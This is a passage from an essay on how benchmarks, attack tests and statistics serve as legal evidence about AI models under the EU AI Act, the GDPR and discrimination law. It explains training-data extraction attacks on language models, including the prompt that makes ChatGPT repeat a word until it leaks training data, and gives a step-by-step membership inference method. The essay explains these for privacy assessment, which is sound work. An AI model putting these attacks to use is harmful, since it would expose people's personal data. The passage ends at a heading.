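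Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on the provider's tests, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Office can do this when the information it has requested is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access may be fined. The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page.

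### Which risks the questions cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular benchmarks cover the risks in the Code. They chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. The largest was MMLU, with 115,700 exam questions in 57 subjects, followed by BBQ, a test of social bias. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with whichever of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities the question tested. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as making false statements.

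On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. These averages weight each benchmark equally, so the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, count as much as all of MMLU. Of all the questions pooled together, about 54% tested hallucination, 29% social bias and 19% unreliable performance. The shares overlap because one question can have several labels.

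No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research. None tested whether models collude or come into conflict with one another. Only 5 questions concerned autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and 31 concerned cyberattacks.

Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand to check the model's labels. The model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It missed about a quarter of the experts' capability labels. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zero counts would hold even with considerable labelling error. This seems right, since a model that misses a quarter of the relevant questions should still find some if there are many.

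Some of the other figures deserve less confidence. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, as tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. It labelled exactly the same number as tests of hallucination. Prandi and colleagues take this as a sign that the exam's designers made harmful use a priority, but it looks more like a labelling error, and the expert reviewers checked only 30 of the exam's questions. The hallucination figure is also generous, because a wrong answer to an MMLU exam question counts as a hallucination even if the model didn't know the answer.

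The paper also reports that 88.2% of the questions cover the risk of harmful manipulation. Prandi and colleagues got this figure by adding up the questions on hallucination, bias and three other components, so a question with two of these labels counts twice. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, directly test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

The choice of benchmarks partly explains the gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which weren't among the six benchmarks studied. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature and lists several efforts to test for CBRN risks, while tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. The study therefore doesn't show that these dangers go untested, but a provider can't use a high MMLU score as evidence that its model poses none of them.

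### What published scores are meant to prove

Developers mostly publish benchmark scores to show what their models can do. Prandi and colleagues reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and found MMLU in all five companies' documents. Developers offer an MMLU score as proof of broad knowledge. Providers can also include it in the technical documentation that Article 53 requires, which must contain evaluation results. The score then helps to prove that the provider has documented the model.

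OpenAI and Anthropic also cited BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer. A good score supports the claim that the model avoids such answers, but not a general claim that it doesn't discriminate. In COMPL-AI's tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98 on BBQ and 0.13 on giving similar recommendations to people with different protected characteristics.

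At least one developer has published results closer to what the Code requires. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers mentions CBRN test results that show whether a model succeeded at least once in five attempts. Such a result is evidence about both the model's dangerous capabilities and whether the developer tried hard enough to find them.

In a press notice, LatticeFlow AI, which helped build COMPL-AI, used the suite's scores to announce "critical compliance gaps" in DeepSeek's distilled models (small models trained to imitate a larger one), citing weaknesses in cybersecurity and bias. But the COMPL-AI paper, which has LatticeFlow staff among its authors, warns that the suite is not official auditing software and that its results have no legally binding meaning. A European Commission spokesperson welcomed the suite, according to Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces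 EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI*, but that doesn't make its scores proof of compliance or breach.

### The case for benchmarks

Despite these problems, a benchmark score is often better evidence than a written assurance. If a provider writes that its model identifies itself as an AI, an assessor has little to check. In COMPL-AI's short test, Yi-34B gave the wrong answer 47 times, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Assessors can also put the same questions to competing models, which helps a regulator with limited staff decide which models to examine first.

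Vanschoren adds that safety benchmarks test directly for harmful behaviour, whereas with capability tests regulators must infer danger from general ability. A model of middling ability may still help someone carry out a cyberattack. AILuminate tests models with prompts designed to elicit dangerous or illegal responses, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. Some of the prompts are private to make cheating harder.

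Vanschoren thinks benchmarks are not enough and wants human experts to attack the models as well. Fixed questions can miss unexpected kinds of harm, and skilled attackers can get around them. One survey found 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only a narrow topic or use questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren also suggests updating safety benchmarks about every six months.

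Only simple benchmarks are cheap. Vanschoren considers thorough safety benchmarking expensive, and therefore recommends cheap tests for every general-purpose model, followed by more demanding ones for models that are highly capable or intended for high-risk uses. The study is mainly about deciding which models should count as posing systemic risk, and benchmarks are better suited to that than to proving compliance. A false alarm from a cheap test leads to more testing, but if a provider relies on the same test to show that its model is safe, there may be no further test to catch what it missed.

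## Attack tests and the GDPR

All twelve models got a perfect score on COMPL-AI's email address test. A developer may want to make the much stronger claim that its model is anonymous even though it was trained on personal data. The GDPR covers only information about identified or identifiable people, so it wouldn't apply to such a model.

This claim can have major legal consequences. According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of the model's later use. If personal data remain in the model, the unlawful training may make that use unlawful too. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*, by two members of the EDPB's staff (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025), warns that "the bar is high" for anonymity.

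### The test for an anonymous model

A model usually stores only weights, not a list of people, but the EDPB considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights and that someone may be able to extract it. A national authority should therefore accept a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning every person whose data the developer used. A hiring model that protects 99.9% of the 100,000 applicants in its training data still exposes 100 people, so it does not qualify as anonymous.

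An "insignificant" likelihood can still be above zero. The authority considers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and what else the person might know. A model may therefore pass while only a company's staff can access it, but fail once the company offers it for download. Some models fail without any test, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that person.

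The opinion lists four kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive. The authority first looks at the model's design, including how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out and whether it used training methods that limit memorisation. Output filters also count, but only for part of the test. A filter may stop a chatbot from printing a phone number without removing the number from the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

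Audits, such as code reviews, can confirm that the developer built the model as planned. The authority also considers the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of attack tests. The documentation should record who tested the model, when, how and with what results. It should also give the ratio of training data to parameters, since a model with many parameters and little data has more room to memorise. If the authority can't confirm from this evidence that the developer took effective measures, it can conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer with poor records may therefore be unable to establish that its model is anonymous, even if every attack on the model has failed.

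### Known attacks and new ones

According to paragraph 55 of the opinion, a model's success against widely known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The paragraph's examples include regurgitation, where the model repeats its training data, and model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs training data from the model.

ChatGPT shows why this limit matters. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which the opinion cites, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that existing attacks worked on models without chat training but not on ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to print other text instead, and it gave out training data at 150 times its normal rate. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data word for word. A developer that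 had run only the older attacks could have honestly reported that the model passed, even though it was vulnerable to this one.

A model can memorise text that is rare in its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these passages each appeared in only one training document. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones.

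Memorisation can be very uneven. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost completely, including the first *Harry Potter* novel, but not most of the books they tested. An average over all the books would have looked reassuring, so a developer can't infer from a low average that every record is safe. The memorised books are famous and probably appear many times in the training data, so the result is little evidence of how often a model memorises an ordinary person's CV.

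### Membership inference

Many attack tests ask a narrower question than whether a model will print someone's data. Membership inference is a test of whether someone can tell from a model that a given record was in its training data. Suppose an attacker has Anna's CV and wants to know whether a developer used it to train a hiring model. A strong version of the attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) set out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, works roughly as follows:

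1. The attacker trains many similar models, half of them on data that include Anna's CV and half on data that don't.
2. The attacker measures each model's error on the CV. Models that have trained on it usually make a smaller error.
3. The attacker measures the hiring model's error on the same CV.
4. The attacker calculates whether this error is more typical of the models that trained on the CV or of the others.
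5. If the evidence for training is stronger than a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the CV was in the data.

Membership can be sensitive in itself. If the developer trained the model on one employer's rejected applicants, the attacker learns that Anna applied there and was rejected. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that updates the regulators' 2014 advice, also notes that membership can be a first step towards inferring other things about a person.

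Developers often report the attack's average accuracy, which is the wrong measure for a duty owed to each person. Suppose a tester tries the attack on 1,000 people whose CVs are in the training data and 1,000 whose CVs aren't. The attack flags 20 people in the first group and one in the second with high confidence, and does no better than chance on everyone else. Its overall accuracy is about 50.5%, so the developer could report that it is barely better than chance, even though 20 of the 21 people it flagged are in the training data.

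An attack that is right 60% of the time about everybody has a much higher average accuracy than the first attack, but when it flags someone in this test, there is a 40% chance that it is wrong. Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly flags). The first attack finds 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

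The risk this figure implies also depends on how many people the attacker has to search. If the 1,000 members are among a million people, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms alongside 20 correct answers, so only about 2% of the flagged people are members. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a technique can count as successful "even if it only succeeds against a single individual". But the draft also concludes that correctly inferring one employee's salary, with no way to tell whose it is, doesn't identify anyone. A useful test report would therefore state how many people a realistic attacker has to choose from.

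The false-positive rate can be wrong if the tester's non-members are applicants who wrote their CVs after the model was trained, because the attack may only be detecting newer CVs. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that most such attacks can't prove that a developer used a particular record. Extracting the record word for word can be much better proof. The developer can avoid the false-positive problem by choosing at random, before training, which CVs to leave out. An outsider usually can't do this, so the developer, who has the strongest interest in a good result, is also best placed to run a sound test.

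Results for language models are somewhat reassuring. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic settings, a text from the training data scored higher than one from outside it less than 70% of the time. Retraining the model could also reverse many verdicts on individual texts. But these models were small by current standards, and the 70% figure is another average. Unusual records may be easier to attack, and the EDPB warns about outliers in particular in its draft.

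### A mathematical limit on every attack

Failed attacks can't show that a better attack would fail. A proof of differential privacy can, because it holds however anyone attacks the model. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set without one person's record. A training method M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

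P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result only by a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models from which an attacker would conclude that Anna's CV was in the data. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

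true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The attack in the example found 2% of members with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If δ is negligible, e^ε must be at least 0.02 / 0.001 = 20, so ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. If the developer had claimed an ε of 1, the attack could have found at most 0.27% of members, so this result would refute the claim, subject to sampling error.

The table shows the largest share of members that any attack could find, with δ again negligible.

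| ε | At 0.1% false positives | At 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.007% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.15% |
| 8 | No limit | 3.0% |

An attack can therefore prove that a model leaks, but only a proof about its training can set an upper limit on the leak. A successful attack shows that ε is at least a certain size, while a failed one is compatible with any ε because the attacker may have lacked skill. The upper limit also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a list of passed tests does not do under paragraph 55.

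The legal value of the proof depends on ε. The EDPB's opinion describes the use of techniques like differential privacy as a crucial consideration but sets no maximum ε. At an ε of 8, the proof does not rule out an attack that identifies every member at 0.1% false positives, so a developer that tells the authority only that it "used differential privacy" has given very little evidence that the model resists such attacks.

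The proof also protects whatever the developer counted as one record, which may not include all of a person's data. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters and an ε of at most 2, but that guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If one person's data fill five sequences, the guarantee for that person weakens to an ε of 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. The protection also reduces the model's performance, which Google compares to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

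A proof can also fail because of a programming error, and it covers only the training run it describes, so attack tests are a useful check. If a developer claims an ε of 1 and an attack indicates that it is at least 3, there is an error in the proof, the code or the test.

Differential privacy closely matches a test in the EDPB's draft guidelines. To decide whether an inference about someone comes from that person's data, the draft suggests comparing two versions of the supposedly anonymous data, one produced with the person's records and one without. If the inference works equally well in both, it comes from general knowledge about the population. For example, a hiring model may have learned that people who change jobs often tend to leave early, and an employer may apply this to Anna. That can be unfair to her, but it doesn't show that the model contains her CV. Differential privacy limits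 the difference between the two versions, so a proof with a small ε is evidence on the point the draft treats as decisive.

### Who has to prove that protection was adequate

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on the burden of proof in a case about security, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21). Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency, and personal data from those systems appeared online. The breach affected more than 6 million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared someone would misuse her data. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

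*Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, explains that the agency, as controller, must prove that its protective measures were appropriate, and that a court can't infer from a break-in alone that they weren't. The agency can't meet this burden just by describing its plans, because the CJEU requires the national court to examine the measures themselves, how the controller applied them and their practical effect on security.

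The Bulgarian court had also asked whether an expert report is necessary and sufficient proof. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023), the CJEU answered that it can't systematically be either. A controller might therefore win without a report or lose with a favourable one. By analogy, a favourable report from an outside security firm shouldn't settle whether a model is anonymous. A court would still want to know which attacks the firm tried, how much access it had and whether a more determined attacker could have done better.

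A successful attack doesn't by itself prove a violation of Article 32, which requires appropriate security measures, because the CJEU accepts that even good measures won't prevent every breach. But if an attacker can extract a person's CV from a model by means that people are reasonably likely to use, the model isn't anonymous, however careful its developer was.

### Which attackers count

The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026 and consulted on them until 30 October, so the final text may differ. It proposes three criteria for anonymous data. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link the data to other data about the same person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from that person's data. Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If data fail one, they need further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

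The draft also follows a CJEU ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. An employer that can only query a hiring model may have no realistic way to recover a CV from it, while the developer, which holds the weights, might do so easily. Anyone who claims that a model is anonymous should therefore specify for whom, and the tests should give the attacker at least as much access as those parties have.

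This also limits what a successful attack proves. The draft lets a developer ignore differences in what attackers can do. Data that pass even then are anonymous, but a third party can't treat a failure as definitive proof that the data are personal, because the attack may need resources that no realistic attacker has. Membership inference with hundreds of specially trained models could be such an attack, especially if training them requires other applicants' CVs.

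Developers shouldn't rely too much on this argument. The draft lists rogue employees, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies among the possible attackers. It discourages arguments that nobody would be motivated to attack, and doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster, so an attack that was unrealistic when the developer tested the model may become realistic while the model is still in use. The draft recommends reassessing the risk periodically.

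Regulators have also dealt with anonymity claims outside AI models. In May 2026, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), sent the Commission comments on its plan for Google to share anonymised search data with competitors. They stressed the need to evaluate the practical effect of the proposed measures and warned that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere. Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymised data that were not anonymous, according to Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*

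### Duties that no output test can settle

Even a truly anonymous model has a history that the GDPR covers. The developer processed personal data when it collected the CVs and trained the model on them, and authorities can still act against it for doing so unlawfully. The employer also processes personal data whenever it feeds a new applicant's CV into the model. For most of the duties involved, the evidence lies in records and procedures:

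| Duty | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Legal basis (Article 6) | For "legitimate interest", an assessment of the developer's interest, its need for the data and people's competing rights |
| Purpose limitation (Article 5) | A specific purpose for each stage of the work |
| Data minimisation (Article 5) | The criteria for collecting data, the filters used, and reasons for not using synthetic or anonymous data |
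| Transparency (Articles 12 to 14) | The notices people received, or grounds for an exception |
| Sensitive data (Article 9) | An exception that covers the data |
| Right to object (Article 21) | A procedure that lets people object |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | The assessment itself, if the processing is likely to be high-risk |

The EDPB cites a CJEU ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. CVs often mention a disability or trade union work, so training a model on them may have been unlawful even if the model never repeats those details.

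Developers that scrape data from the web have to make many of these decisions before they have a model to test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July 2026, suggests that they define precise criteria for what to collect and that they exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. An output test can still help to prove a breach. If a chatbot prints someone's medical history from its training data, the developer can hardly claim to have collected no health data.

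### The pending reform

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which could have made anonymity easier to claim. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, strongly urged lawmakers to reject this change, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* notice of February 2026.

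The member states agreed on their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the test for anonymous models would stay as it is. They also backed a new Article 88bis, which would allow companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use for AI training has been legally disputed, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

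Critics think the new article goes much further than that. The privacy group noyb argues that companies' interests would generally override people's rights, and that the safeguards the Council mentions would apply anyway. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the change a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The EDPB considers a special provision unnecessary, since developers can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases.

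None of this is law yet. According to KIberblick, the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. If the final law keeps Article 88bis, developers will find it easier to defend their legal basis for training and may have less need to claim that their models are anonymous. Until then, they have to justify their training under the current rules.

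## Selection statistics and discrimination law

A hiring model can comply with every rule on personal data and still discriminate. Whether it discriminates depends largely on whom it selects, so the main behavioural evidence is a comparison of selection rates between groups.

In the United States, a disparate-impact case under Title VII has up to three steps. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, draws these steps from the statute. The applicant must first demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by demonstrating that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.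 A developer's bias test usually addresses only the first step.

### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. pymetrics also uses 80% as its warning threshold. The rule is a rough guide for enforcement, and a court can find disparate impact even when the ratio is above 80%, or find none when it is below.

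Courts often ask instead how likely the gap would be if selection had nothing to do with sex or race. For reasonably large samples, the usual test is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. The result expresses the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to doubt that chance explained it.

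The two tests can disagree in both directions:

| Women selected | Men selected | Ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.75 | About 1.5 | Disparity | No clear disparity |
| 4,300 of 5,000 | 4,500 of 5,000 | 0.96 | About 6 | No disparity | Disparity |

In the first case, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. Selecting two more women would have brought the ratio to 0.8.

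In the second case, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a billion times. The gap doesn't violate the four-fifths rule because the rule compares pass rates, and both are high. Women fail 14% of the time and men 10%, so women are 1.4 times as likely to fail. If 90% of men pass, the women's pass rate can drop to 72% before the ratio of pass rates falls below 0.8. At 72%, women fail nearly three times as often as men.

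Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because with enough applicants they detect gaps that hardly matter. If a model selects 40% of 500,000 men and 39.7% of 500,000 women, z is about 3. The Guidelines try to deal with both problems. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small. Courts disagree about whether the gap must be practically significant. *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) concerned a drug test that about 99% of Black police officers passed. A federal appeals court held that a statistically significant gap was enough for the first step of a disparate impact claim.

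A useful test report would therefore give the ratio, z, the number of applicants and the failure rates. Some officials distrust all of these methods. The US consumer protection agency's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* lists as "suspect methodologies" both the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test, a significance test suited to small samples.

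The FTC's point about missing data is stronger. Many firms don't know their applicants' race, so analysts infer it from surnames and addresses. Critics say this method produces many errors for minorities. Those errors can make the measured gap larger or smaller than the real one.

### Good totals and bad steps

Some employers defend a discriminatory step by pointing to a fair overall result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), state employees who wanted a promotion first had to pass a written test. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates, and argued that this result defeated the discrimination claim.

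The Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Title VII protects individuals, so promoting one Black employee doesn't compensate another whom the test excluded. Similarly, an employer whose model screens out too many women can't defend the model by showing that its recruiters hired many of the women who passed. The employer needs figures for each step that can eliminate applicants.

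Totals across different jobs can also mislead. Suppose a model selects 20% of 1,000 men and 14% of 200 women for warehouse jobs, and 60% of 200 men and 42% of 1,000 women for office jobs. For each job, the women's selection rate is 0.7 times the men's. Across both jobs, however, the model selects 27% of the men and 37% of the women, which looks like a bias against men. A vendor that pools applicants from many employers in one audit can easily get a similar result.

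The focus on single steps also makes claims harder to bring, because the applicant has to identify the practice that causes the disparity. Title VII makes an exception if the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis. An employer that can't say what each part of its system contributes may therefore have to justify the whole system.

### Proving that a model is job related

Under the Guidelines, an employer justifies a test that has a disparate impact mainly through a validation study. The study can show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test's content represents the job, or that the test measures a trait the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for the first kind of study, 19 for the second and 25 for the third.

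The obvious way to validate a hiring model is to compare its scores with later performance ratings. If supervisors underrate women and the developer trains the model on their ratings, the model will tend to underrate women too, and its scores will still correlate well with the ratings. Researchers call this label bias. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a validation study partly because supervisors had ranked employees by vague standards.

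Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied label bias in seven datasets. They changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for some members of the disadvantaged group, trained models on the altered data, and tested them on unaltered data. They concluded that label bias, combined with proxies, can cause far more discrimination than having too few members of that group in the data. Proxies are features that reveal a protected characteristic, such as a first name on a CV, so deleting the "sex" field doesn't make a model fair. An employer usually has no unbiased labels to test against, so its validation study could miss the problem.

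The Office of Legal Counsel would require much less of employers. It considers aptitude tests and similar procedures presumptively job related, so only a practice with no plausible link to the job would fail. It also argues that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. On this reading, a developer would hardly need a validation study. But the opinion doesn't bind the courts, and according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), it neither amends Title VII nor ends private claims.

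### The search for a less discriminatory model

At the third step, the applicant has to offer an alternative, which for a hiring model could be another model of similar accuracy. There are often many such models, a phenomenon called predictive multiplicity, and some may well have a smaller gap between groups.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that firms should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models before using a model in hiring, credit or housing. The practical case is strong because the developer has the data and the code, while a rejected applicant has neither and could rarely prove that a less discriminatory model existed.

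The Office of Legal Counsel puts the whole burden of showing an alternative on the applicant. In its view, the alternative must work equally well, including on cost, and the applicant should lose if the evidence on this is reasonably debatable. The statute also refers to an employer that "refuses" to adopt an alternative, which suggests that someone must propose one first.

Another objection is that comparing models by their racial outcomes means taking race into account. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But the Court also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A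 developer that compares models before release seems closer to designing a test than to discarding results. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably disagree, because it treats even neutral measures as discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance.

It can also be hard to say when two models are equally good. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no purely numerical definition works and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. In 2024, the online lender Upstart and its independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, couldn't agree on whether a model with smaller disparities predicted well enough to be a real alternative.

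### Picking the best fairness result

A developer that searches through many models can also underestimate the gap between groups. In *D-hacking* (2024), Black, Gillis and Hall compare the problem to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. A developer may train hundreds of models, or divide its data into training and test sets in many ways, and keep the version with the smallest gap. That gap is small partly by luck, so it will tend to be larger with new applicants. This can happen without dishonesty if an engineer simply picks the version with the best score.

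Suppose a model selects 40% of men and 30% of women in the long run, a true ratio of 0.75. In a test on 200 men and 200 women, the ratio will still come out above 0.8 about a third of the time. A developer that tests the model on several such samples and reports only the best result will probably pass.

Black, Gillis and Hall want regulators to specify how firms should test for bias robustly, because requiring only that firms test leaves this loophole open. An assessor can already ask how many models and data splits the developer tried, and ask for a result on data the developer didn't use to choose the model. A full record of the search could also help applicants. If the developer rejected an equally accurate model with a much smaller gap, applicants might find in its files the alternative that the third step requires.

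### Indirect discrimination in the EU

Under EU law, a neutral criterion is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law has no four-fifths rule, and the size of the gap an applicant must show before the burden of proof shifts to the employer varies from case to case.

*Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The CJEU asked whether a "considerably smaller" percentage of women could comply, and said these figures did not appear to show this. But it added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found the gap large enough because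 it had lasted for years, but upheld the rule as justified. A significance test would have helped little, since chance could hardly explain such a gap among millions of workers.

An opaque system can shift the burden of proof to the employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements, and its staff couldn't tell how it calculated them. Men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The CJEU held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. By analogy, an employer that can't explain its hiring model's scores may have to disprove discrimination once an applicant shows a gap.

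Rejected applicants have difficulty getting the figures because they usually know only their own results. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that EU equality law gave an applicant no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else. However, a court may consider a complete refusal to disclose information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. A developer that keeps all its test results secret may therefore weaken its customer's defence.

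### Whether software can judge fairness

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that EU discrimination law depends too much on context to be turned into a fixed test. Judges decide which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be to count and what evidence to accept. The CJEU has set no consistent thresholds, so a developer that programs in a limit of 0.8 is making a decision that belongs to a court.

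"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" recommends that developers report conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones. When a model selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, women make up 54% of those rejected and 43% of those selected. The developer repeats the comparison among similar applicants, such as those for the same job. A court can then decide whether the difference matters.

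One could reply that some cases need much less weighing. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that some biased models discriminate directly, for example by relying on a feature inseparable from sex. EU law allows far fewer justifications for direct discrimination than for indirect discrimination, so proof that a model uses such a feature could be almost enough to decide the case.

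A more technical reply is to build the legal distinctions into the measure. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) ask a lender to publish, in advance, a diagram of how gender may affect its decisions, with each path marked as allowed or forbidden. Their measure is the share of applicants whose outcome would change because of the forbidden paths alone. They tested it on 10,000 synthetic loan applicants. When gender affected approval only through debt and credit scores, which they had marked as allowed, the measure was zero, even though the model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women. When they added direct discrimination, the measure rose to 0.430. Ordinary fairness measures respond to both kinds of gap, so they can't be used to distinguish them.

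But when Kareem and Çeliktaş left the discriminatory path out of the diagram, the measure fell from 0.430 to 0.012, the same as in data with no added bias. A lender could therefore appear not to discriminate by leaving such a path out of its diagram. Someone also has to decide whether credit scores that differ by gender are an allowed path, and a court would face the same question of justification. The method is useful because it makes this decision visible, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell are right that software can't make it.

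### Benchmarks, audits and anti-bias testing

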